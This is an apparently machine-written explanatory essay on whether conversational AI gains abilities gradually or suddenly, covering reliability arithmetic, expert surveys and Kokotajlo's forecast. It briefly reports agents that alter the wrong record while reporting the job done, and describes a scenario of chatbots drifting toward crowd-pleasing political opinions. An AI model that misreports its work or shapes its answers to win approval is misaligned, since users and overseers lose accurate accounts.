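# Whether conversational AI gains human-like abilities gradually or suddenly, and in what order

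## Three questions about how AI abilities develop

Conversational AI systems are programs that answer people in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT. These systems could write poems and argue about politics before anyone could trust them to pay a bill, or trust a robot to fold the laundry. In March 2024 Joanna Maciejewska, a science-fiction and fantasy author in Virginia, wrote on the social network X that AI was going in the "wrong direction". She wanted it to do her laundry and dishes and leave the art and writing to her, but she saw it doing the opposite. The post drew nearly 3 million views in less than a week, according to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*.

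Others have kept making the same complaint. Rasool (2024), in *Dear scientists, we don't need Chat GPT to write us poetry*, asked for robots that do housework. Arab News' *When intelligence serves, not replaces* builds an argument about art and meaning on Maciejewska's sentence. Wink, in *Moravec's Paradox*, connects it to the 1988 observation of that name, that reasoning is easy for machines and movement is hard. In August 2026, Rotkiewicz asked a roboticist why AI can write a poem but can't yet fold a T-shirt or open an oven, in *AI napisze poemat, ale koszulki jeszcze nie złoży i nie otworzy piekarnika*.

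A day after her post, Maciejewska added that she didn't want a laundry robot. She wanted AI to take over the tasks people hate, such as doing taxes. Unlike folding a shirt, preparing a tax return requires only a computer, some documents and accuracy, so the difficulty of building robotic hands doesn't explain her complaint about taxes.

Part of the complaint is about what people ought to build, and no measurement will settle that. But one of the replies on X made a claim of fact: art and writing had simply turned out to be easier for AI than washing dishes. Three questions of fact are tangled up here. Order is about which abilities come first. Speed is about how an ability arrives: gradually, with success at a task rising through many intermediate levels over successive systems, or suddenly, going from rare to usual within one or a few of them. Evenness is about whether the weak areas catch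 up with the strong ones. (Researchers call the unevenness jaggedness, meaning strong performance on some tasks beside failure on others that people find no harder.)

The complaint can be read as answering all three questions, by claiming that AI learned to make art first, that it did so suddenly, and that it will never do the laundry. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two are false.

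The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote from evidence published before December 2025, includes a list of abilities that gives some evidence about order. According to the report, most experts agree that general-purpose AI can converse fluently in many languages but cannot do useful robotic work such as housework, so conversation came first. The list doesn't show whether fluent conversation developed gradually or suddenly, or when robots might be able to do housework.

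Poetry provides a rough but useful record of how quickly an ability develops. In *GPT-3*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reported how many samples he had to read to find one poem worth showing to anybody. With the smallest version of GPT-2, a text-predicting system that OpenAI released in 2019, he read a few hundred. With the largest version he read 50 to 100, and with GPT-3, in 2020, he read about five, sometimes three. His success rate rose in stages, from under 1% to 1–2% and then to 20% or more. The last step was very steep, but GPT-3 is 116 times the size of the largest GPT-2, and a model of some size in between might have had an intermediate success rate. These are one reader's impressions, and the GPT-3 figure holds only once he had worked out how to word the request. Even if the figures are exactly right, they don't show whether the ability to do tax returns came before or after the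 ability to write poems, or whether one will catch up with the other.

Evenness needs the same system, or its successor, on several kinds of work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 office tasks from five lines of business, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim, and gave each AI system twenty attempts at every task. Here are the success rates of two versions of Claude, the model that the company Anthropic makes:

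| Line of business | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 69% | 81% |
| IT support in a bank | 36% | 71% |
| IT and staff support in a consultancy | 28% | 66% |
| Car insurance | 8% | 66% |
| Travel booking | 21% | 50% |

The gap between the best and worst areas roughly halved, from 60 points to 31, so the weak areas caught up a lot. Retail stayed on top throughout. It is harder to tell whether car insurance scores rose suddenly from 8% to 66%, because Anthropic made at least one model between the models with those scores, Opus 4.7, and it does not appear in the published results. Car insurance was not hard for every AI system, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65% there and 68% in retail.

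### How developers make a language model

GPT-3 and Claude are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer, converse and act. A neural network is a large set of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections (the "weights") determine its output for a given input. In pre-training, the network processes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

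The model writes by predicting the next piece of text, adding it, and predicting again. Software usually picks among the more likely pieces partly at random, so the same request for a poem produces a different poem each time.

Pre-training produces a "base model", which continues documents and doesn't particularly converse. In 2020, people using GPT-3 had to write the start of a document that would naturally continue with the text they wanted. To get a plain summary of a passage, for example, Gwern put "My second grader asked me what this passage means" before it.

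Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that people can talk to. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In one version, the reward is based on human feedback, so the model shifts towards answers that people prefer. In another, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, which works for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers.

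More recently, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and answered "a coffee bean".

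The sugar-cube answer came with a line-by-line justification and a compliment on the wordplay. This is an example of fluency, which means language that reads as competent and natural, whether or not it is correct.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or a robot body. Developers build software agents by connecting a language model to code that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model proposes an action, the code carries it out and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats. The same model can therefore write a sonnet in a chat window and pay a gas bill through a browser, where the code turns its output into actions.

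Arguments about how AI abilities develop repeatedly mention verse, social critique, errands and household chores. Social critique means identifying what is wrong with a society's arrangements and arguing the case. Maciejewska's post is a short example. An errand is a practical task of several steps that someone does on a computer. *ClawBench* (2026) collects 153 tasks on 144 online platforms. Most are errands, such as buying things, booking appointments and sending off job applications. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds choosing products and planning trips. Because these tasks can have several right results, it sets the criteria for success beforehand and leaves the choice to the agent. A household chore is physical work in a home, such as folding laundry or loading a dishwasher. The 2024 complaint covers both an errand (taxes) and a chore (dishes).

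### Best performance and reliability

Reliability is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task under varied conditions. The variation can be as slight as a change of wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Best performance, by contrast, is the best result a system produces over several tries.

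A system that writes a good poem once in ten tries may satisfy its user, while one that pays a bill correctly nine times in ten may not, even though the second succeeds nine times as often.

The poet's user asks for ten drafts and keeps the one they like. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. With 22 drafts, it rises to 90%. The bill payer's user needs every payment to be right. If each payment independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of ten correct payments in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so the chance of at least one wrong payment is also 65%. With one bill a month, the chance of a year without errors is 28%. To raise that to 90%, the system would have to get each bill right about 99.1% of the time.

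If $p$ is the chance of success on one try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, called "pass@k", is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ tries succeed, called "pass^k", is $p^k$. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) applies these formulas to an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. The agent has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 34.3% chance of handling three requests in a row correctly.

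Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate. The score is 1 for a system that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The poet, which succeeds one time in ten, gets 0.64 because it fails consistently, and the bill payer gets the same score by succeeding nine times in ten.

So the difference has to lie in how much harm a failure does and who notices it. A bad poem wastes the minute it takes to read, and the user finds out that it is bad by reading it. Variety between drafts even helps, because it gives the user something to choose from. A bad payment has already left the account, and it may look just like a good one. In some of the failures that Li and colleagues recorded, an agent could change the wrong record and report that it had finished the job. When Rabanser and colleagues tested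 agents on simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

How reliable an AI needs to be also depends on whether someone checks its work. An AI that pays bills can be acceptable if it gets nine in ten right, provided it shows each payment to its user before sending it. A greetings-card company that printed every poem unread could not accept one bad poem in ten. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone.

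The formulas above assume that every try has the same chance of success, but in real systems the chance varies from task to task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts in Li and colleagues' tests. If that had been its chance on every task, it would have got all twenty attempts right on about 0.03% of tasks. It actually did so on 47.5% of them, and on the rest it succeeded a bit more than a third of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts. It solved 89% of tasks at least once in twenty tries, which reflects its best performance, but it got all twenty right on only 11%, which matters more to someone who has to depend on it. Opus 5's pattern is easier to work with, provided that the user can find out which tasks it fails on and avoid giving it those.

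This affects the order in which abilities seem to appear, because people tend to grade poetry by best performance and errands by reliability. Gwern argued that GPT-3 should be judged by whether any prompt works, since samples can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. By that standard, GPT-3 could write poetry in 2020, even though only one in five of its poems was good. People wouldn't consider an agent able to pay bills if it paid only one in five correctly. Some of poetry's lead over errands therefore comes from the grading. It is hard to tell how much without holding both to the same success rate, as researchers do when they measure a model's time horizon (the length of task it completes at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%).

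## The view that art and argument would come last

Many people used to expect the opposite of what Maciejewska complained about. They thought machines would take over routine work, first bookkeeping and then housework, and would write poems and political arguments last, if at all.

People had good reasons to expect art and argument to come last. A programmer in 1950 or 1980 got a computer to do something by writing out every step. That works for a tax return, because tax offices publish the rules, but even poets can't state rules that reliably produce a good elegy. Social critique looked even harder, because the critic has to decide what matters. Two people who agree on every fact about a factory can still disagree about whether its owners treat the workers badly. Poems and critiques also seem to draw on experiences that computers haven't had. People who write well about grief, for example,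 have usually lost someone.

Almost any adult can fold a shirt, but few can write a poem that strangers want to read, so the poem looks like the harder task. The record up to the early 2010s fitted this view, since software prepared tax returns and robots welded cars while computer-written verse was mostly a curiosity.

However, nobody can state how their fingers find the collar of a shirt in a heap of washing either. If a lack of rules makes poetry come late, it should make laundry come late too. By this argument, only tax returns clearly come early.

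### Jefferson's demand and Turing's examination

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester, gave the best-known version of the view about poetry in a June 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work.

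The mathematician Alan Turing, who was then working on Manchester University's new computer, answered Jefferson in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper proposed the "imitation game", in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Turing quoted Jefferson and pointed out that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. By Jefferson's standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. People don't hold each other to this standard, and Turing doubted that Jefferson wanted to.

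He suggested an oral examination instead, like the ones teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood something or only memorised it. In his imagined example, the machine has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's comparison of someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner tries "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner suggests that Mr Pickwick, the cheerful Dickens character, might remind people of Christmas, which is a winter's day. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

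A machine that could keep this up would need to understand metre, what winter suggests to readers, and which objections are fair. It would be good at criticism as well as verse. The examination doesn't test for feeling, and Turing didn't claim that it did. He granted that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't think the mystery had to be solved before asking whether machines could think.

Jefferson's sentence therefore makes two demands, that the poem be good and that it come from felt emotion, and a poem can meet either without the other. A grieving teenager can write a terrible poem out of real feeling, and a professional can write a moving anniversary verse for a couple he has never met. Readers can check whether a poem is good, and researchers have since run blind comparisons of human and AI verse. Whether emotion caused the poem isn't visible on the page. Training has shaped the odds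 of every word a language model produces, so "the chance fall of symbols" describes the process poorly, but that doesn't settle whether the model felt anything.

Jefferson didn't give a date for either demand, so he didn't strictly predict that poetry would come last. He later recalled that his friend Turing had expected a machine to write a sonnet soon, though perhaps one that only another computer would enjoy. Turing's game doesn't require poetry. In one of his sample exchanges, the questioner asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying it never could write poetry. The player then takes half a minute to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong.

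The dispute has continued since machines began writing sonnets. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) grants that ChatGPT writes them effortlessly, but argues that language models are still only very sophisticated "calculators" for words. Jefferson could have agreed without changing his position, because he had never offered to accept a sonnet alone as proof.

### Frey and Osborne's three obstacles

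In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, quantified this kind of intuition. In *The Future of Employment* they asked which jobs computers could take over, given that machine learning had moved beyond hand-written rules. They identified three remaining obstacles.

One was creative intelligence. They argued that a program can easily produce something new, but that people disagree about what makes a new thing valuable and struggle to explain it clearly enough to put into code. Another was social intelligence, which covers negotiating, persuading and caring for people. Social critique needs at least persuasion. They also listed perception and manipulation, meaning recognising objects in a cluttered place and handling them, which suggests they thought housework was hard for machines as well as art.

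Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine ratings of each occupation in a US government database, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Tax preparers got 99%, maids and housekeeping cleaners 69%, and writers and authors 3.8%.

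This is the order Maciejewska wanted. Frey and Osborne also expected office work, transport and factory work to be automated first. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on the problems of perception and manipulation, and jobs that depend on creative and social intelligence would be automated last.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They extend 70 human judgements to several hundred other occupations, so if the judges were wrong about writing, the model would repeat the mistake. They also describe whole jobs, and an author's job includes finishing books and selling them. A program might write a decent poem long before it could do all of that.

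Frey and Osborne were right that handling objects would be a serious obstacle. Their point about creativity has held up less well, because they assumed that someone would have to define what makes writing good. Training on human feedback doesn't require a definition, because raters only pick the answers they prefer, without having to agree with each other or explain their choices.

### What AI researchers predicted

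AI researchers have estimated years for tasks such as laundry and essay writing in surveys, which neither Jefferson nor Frey and Osborne did. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four of these surveys, with mostly the same questions. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked in May and June 2016 when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. Each task went to a random subset of respondents, so each date below rests on 27 to 45 answers.

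| Task | Standard the machine has to meet | Median, in years from 2016 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Telephone banking | As well as human operators, without annoying customers more | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Simple Python code | Write a sorting program, given a definition of a sorted list and some examples | 8.2 | 2024 |
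| School history essay | High grades, and past plagiarism detectors | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Hit song | Good enough for the US Top 40, delivered as finished audio | 11.4 | 2027 |
| Bestselling fiction | A novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* list | 33 | 2049 |
| Putnam mathematics contest | As well as the best human entrants | 33.8 | 2050 |

The respondents put laundry first and bestselling fiction nearly last, as the older view would suggest. But they put a mathematics contest even later than the bestseller, although the contest's questions have known solutions and involve no feeling. They also expected AI to do laundry more than two years before it could write a short sorting program. So they can't simply have been ranking tasks by how much feeling they need, or by how well rules describe them.

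The order depends partly on the standard set for each task. A robot folding laundry only has to match an ordinary shop worker, while the song and the novel have to match the work of the country's most successful professionals, which almost no human musician or novelist manages. The date for the song might have been much earlier if the question had been about one that a pub audience would tolerate. The fairest comparison in the table is between laundry and the school essay, because a competent person without unusual talent can do both, and the researchers expected laundry to come four years earlier.

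Four years isn't much of a gap when the two dates come from 30 and 42 people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that points the same way, though its groups were even smaller, at 16 to 22 machine-learning researchers. Their median estimates gave AI a 55% chance of folding laundry within ten years, a 25% chance of writing the history essay and a 28% chance of composing a Top 40 song. Over twenty years, laundry rose to 92%, and the essay and the song each rose to 50%.

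The medians also take some assembling. In the 2016 survey, each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's points, giving that person's probability that the task is feasible by year $t$, and then averaged the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

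The median is the year when $F(t)$ reaches one half. If half the respondents expect AI to be able to do a task very soon and half expect it in fifty years, the median can fall in a period when hardly anyone expected it. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls.

### How the predictions turned out

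The date forecast for folding laundry has passed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that most experts still agreed that general-purpose AI couldn't do useful housework. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations, but the survey asked for the speed and quality of a shop employee. One possible defence of the forecast is that a task could count as feasible without anyone having done it. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the third survey, explains that "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. That defence gets weaker each year that companies try to build household robots.

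The essay came early. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 it reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take and which includes essays. Writing for an exam is close to writing for a class, though not quite the same. Whether the essay would pass plagiarism detectors depends on what counts as one. In 2016 these programs mostly compared an essay with existing texts, and a newly generated essay would usually pass. Programs that look for signs of AI writing became common only after ChatGPT, and if an essay has to pass those too, the date is less clear. By the 2016 meaning, the essay came about three years ahead of the forecast, and the researchers had the order of laundry and essay backwards.

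The hit song isn't due until 2027, and the wording makes it hard to judge, because a song can be "good enough" for the Top 40 but never get there without promotion. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart, so it is a much lower bar than the Top 40, and a human may have done much of the work. The bestseller also depends on publicity, and its date is more than twenty years away. The belief that the most successful art would come late has therefore not yet been proved wrong.

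The researchers themselves have moved their dates. All four surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers:

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the first two dates from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and the last two from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024, and about 10% replied. It published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because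 those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

The forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 was writing passable verse by 2020. It then moved twelve years earlier in the survey that followed ChatGPT, and most of the dates for individual tasks moved earlier too. AI Impacts said in a post quoted by DailyAI that the date for bestselling fiction was about nine years earlier than in 2022.

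The exact years are not very reliable. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts got a date of 2042 when it asked about automating every task and 2098 when it asked about automating every occupation. The two questions sound nearly the same, and according to AI Impacts, it isn't clear why the answers are so far apart. Still, "every task" includes writing a bestselling novel. If the respondents were consistent, they gave at least an even chance of that by 2042, seven years before the date that researchers gave for the novel alone in 2016.

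## The view that conversation comes first and errands later

The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry before it could write a school essay. In August 2021, a year after GPT-3's release and fifteen months before ChatGPT's, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong. In his forecast, chatbots are good company for years before anyone can rely on them to buy a USB stick.

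Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst outcomes AI might lead to. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. He wrote the essay for a workshop where people told detailed stories about the future. He began with a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He made each year as realistic as he could, but he expected real events to diverge from the story quickly.

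The story covers conversation, errands and political argument. It has no household robots, so it gives no date for laundry. It also has no forecast for poetry, which GPT-3 could already write if someone picked the best of several attempts.

### The story from 2022 to 2026

In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2022, the big technology companies have trained successors to GPT-3 on images as well as text, then trained them further to answer questions or chat. People enjoy talking to these chatbots and pay for them. But the chatbots are erratic, intellectuals find them shallow, and hardly anyone uses them for anything important. People dream of an assistant that can take the instruction "Buy me a USB stick", compare prices and reviews, and order one. Programmers build early versions, but they aren't much use.

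Excitement peaks in 2023. Investors fund start-ups that build apps on language models, and most of the apps don't work. Everyone says assistants will arrive soon. Kokotajlo compared the mood to the earlier excitement about self-driving cars and delivery drones.

Some of the failed apps start working in 2024, but the public has begun to lose interest because the assistants still haven't arrived. With a bit of extra training a system can do impressive things, but for most tasks nobody can make it reliable enough to do "OK all the time".

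In the story, by 2025 developers care less about making models bigger. They let models run longer before answering, and they train groups of models to work together. They learn to do this with *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then often betray each other. A system built around a language model plays it as well as human experts.

In 2026 the same technology makes assistants work. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, mostly to get help with tasks such as ordering toothpaste or an air purifier, or checking whether a cover letter sounds professional.

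In the story, dependable errands come four years after entertaining conversation. The errands also arrive gradually, since most apps fail in one year, a few work in the next, and useful services follow two years after that. One reader of the essay questioned this pace because someone writing a story one year at a time may feel that every year needs its own news, and might spread the same events over twice as long if writing in two-year steps. This would make the dates unreliable but wouldn't affect the order.

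### From predicting text to running errands

Kokotajlo expected this order because developers could build each kind of system out of the one before it. He explained this reasoning to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Once a model predicts text well, developers can train it to write replies, which makes it a chatbot. They can then train it to write a lot of text for its own use, so that it works towards a better answer bit by bit and looks things up on the way. He called this "notes to self". After that, they can set up several copies of the model, where one hands work to another and a third reviews the result. Kokotajlo called such arrangements "bureaucracies", and most people now call them agent frameworks.

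The essay compares a single run through the network to an intuitive reaction, which draws on a lot of experience but involves no working out. Such a reaction is often enough for conversation, for example to answer a joke. But to buy a USB stick, the system has to remember the price in the first shop while it reads the third shop's page, notice that the cheapest stick has the wrong connector, and avoid ordering twice. Notes let it use what it worked out earlier, much as paper helps a person with long multiplication. A reviewer gives it a chance to catch a mistake before paying.

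A rough calculation, which Kokotajlo didn't include, shows how much this matters. Suppose an errand takes 20 steps, the system gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the errand. The errand then succeeds $0.95^{20}$ of the time, or 36%. If a reviewer catches and fixes half of the mistakes, each step comes out right 97.5% of the time and the errand succeeds 60% of the time. To finish 95% of errands, the system would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. A conversation of 20 replies is still pleasant if one of them is silly, so the same model can be fun to talk to but unreliable at errands such as shopping.

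The steps did come in roughly this order. Google researchers described notes-to-self in January 2022 under the name "chain of thought". In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work this way. This was sooner than Kokotajlo expected. In his forecast for 2024, the notes still tend to turn into gibberish. He told Collier that his 2025 forecast of agents that browse the internet and work for long periods was correct, though he had been wrong about how developers would train them. He also felt "pretty good" about having named 2026 as the year of the assistant.

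That last verdict is his own. Claude Opus 5 still failed about a third of single attempts in Li and colleagues' office tests, so "working" cannot mean dependable here.

### Chatbots that call the system rigged

The essay also describes how chatbots would come to criticise society. Kokotajlo called this "chatbot class consciousness", after Marx's term for workers recognising their shared position and interests.

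In the story, people ask chatbots millions of times a day whether they have feelings and what they think about politics and religion. At first the answers contradict each other, which is embarrassing, so developers train the chatbots to be consistent. Sometimes a chatbot offends a group of people, who post screenshots and complain. The company then adjusts the training until the chatbot gives an acceptable answer, and does the same after the next scandal.

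Users' approval also shapes the answers. A chatbot that flatly denies having feelings is boring, and many people don't believe the denial. So chatbots drift towards answers users find more interesting. They talk about what is painful for them, call the status quo unjust and the system rigged, and say they hope for a world where humans and AIs live together in luxury. People share the best excerpts, and millions of others then ask their own chatbots the same questions.

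This is social critique, but the chatbot arrives at it by learning what people respond well to. Kokotajlo left open whether the chatbots would believe any of it, and he expected this message only from chatbots built for the Western left. Those built for the Western right, China or Russia would settle on other opinions. He also expected companies to make chatbots give disclaimers before talking about their feelings, and some executives to try to stop the chatbots from saying things that might encourage higher taxes or more regulation.

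Chatbots are entertaining in his 2022, but they become reasonably good at discussing politics consistently and at length only over the next few years. They are still a bit incoherent in 2026, when errands start to work. So in the story, entertaining conversation comes long before errands, but sustained political argument comes only slightly earlier, if at all.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind about this part twice. In October 2023 he wrote beneath the essay that he was "basically reversing" it. Users did dislike the cautious chatbots of the time, as he had expected. But the best models were the most expensive to make, so he thought only a few companies would have them. Those companies could all keep their chatbots off touchy subjects without losing customers to a better product. Smaller firms would sell outspoken chatbots to people who wanted them, but most people would use the best model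 most of the time.

Later he added that his first version might have been right after all, for two reasons. Anthropic had published a "constitution" describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. And Elon Musk's company xAI was trying to make its chatbot Grok "based", slang for saying what you think without caring who objects.

When Collier interviewed him, Kokotajlo called the prediction partly right and partly wrong. Companies had first scripted their chatbots to deny having feelings, as he expected, and then moved away from this. But he thought he had probably put too much weight on market forces. Collier argued that Anthropic and xAI had made their choices more out of conviction than to win customers. Anthropic, for example, doesn't want to enforce an answer about Claude's feelings that might one day be false. Kokotajlo replied that the market could still reward a choice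 made for other reasons, and competitors would then copy it.

When he assessed his prediction, he told Collier that he had expected chatbots with "more interesting, nuanced takes". That is a milder claim than the one he made in 2021, when he described chatbots calling the system rigged. Companies' retreat from scripted denials supports only the milder claim. The stronger one depends on what chatbots argue when people ask them about politics, which researchers have studied separately. Collier's impression was that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial questions because their developers train them on similar texts. If so, the training text has shaped the models' politics more than users' approval has.

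### How the forecast scored

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades every prediction that its author could find in the years 2022 to 2024.

| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Sum of the three years | Total as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 | 35 |

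The published totals contain an error, since 19, 8 and 6 add up to 33, while the yearly figures add up to 35. By either count, slightly more than half of the predictions were right, and the share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024. Accuracy should fall over time in a story that builds each year on the one before, because early mistakes carry forward.

The grader also scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness, and the average was 1.43. The yearly figures in the table work out to 1.34. The grader revised some scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works with Kokotajlo, so the table and the average may come from different versions. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier study. The grader called the comparison unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most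 about three.

The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches. Some of the 35 items were vague, such as "the hype is building", and people disagreed about others. The grader listed the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier told Kokotajlo that some companies had trained bigger ones. The grader thought the prediction that the hype would fade in 2024 was one of the worst, but a reader replied that it was completely right.

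Some predictions were precise. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about $5\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and in June 2024 that was exactly the central estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures. The grader had the impression that he did better on technical matters than on effects on society, and that he underestimated what AI would be able to do. But around the end of 2022, Kokotajlo had admitted that the models then available to the public were somewhat worse than he had expected for that December. Progress seems to have been a little behind his story at first and ahead of it later.

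### Propaganda, chip factories and games

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. In the story, governments and political movements train models to persuade people, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship and software. Mormons lead a Christian coalition that has its own email program, social network and payment system. Instead, he said, Musk bought Twitter, and plenty of left-wing users stayed. He was less sure that the propaganda itself had failed to appear, because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. He thought the effect could be as large as he had feared or close to nothing.

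He was also too optimistic about chip factories. In the story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build lots of new plants. According to the 2025 grading, seven plants opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three looked able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier added that the shortage had got worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips use.

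The mistake about games matters more here because, in the story, games were the step between conversation and errands. Kokotajlo expected developers to combine language models with the game-playing programs of the 2010s by training the models on games, starting with *Diplomacy*. Meta built a strong *Diplomacy* player, Cicero, but it came in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and it didn't lead to assistants. Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league whose members didn't know they were facing a program. As Kokotajlo remembers it, Cicero's makers kept it anonymous because people who knew might have tricked it into giving up its position.

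Developers instead made agents by rewarding models for succeeding in practice environments built from mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo was right that developers would take a model that can talk and train it by trial and error on tasks with many steps, but he was wrong about which tasks they would use.

He also expected the assistants of 2026 to play video games with their users. He told Collier that processing the pictures turned out to be very expensive, and that OpenAI wouldn't earn much more by letting ChatGPT play Minecraft with people. The assistants also lacked the ability. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, a children's game, for the first time in May 2026, in about 112,000 steps.

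### Self-driving cars and delivery drones

In the story's 2023 section, self-driving cars and drone delivery "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". Most people in the story think machine learning can't handle the complexity of the real world. A minority think it could if the models were a hundred times bigger, or if the cars could crash a hundred thousand times while they learned. Nobody can afford to try either, so the argument never gets settled.

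This looked reasonable at the end of 2023. California had just suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept growing. It was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 500,000 a week less than two years later (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the end of October it operated in 15 US cities and was preparing to start in London and Tokyo (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, according to state figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

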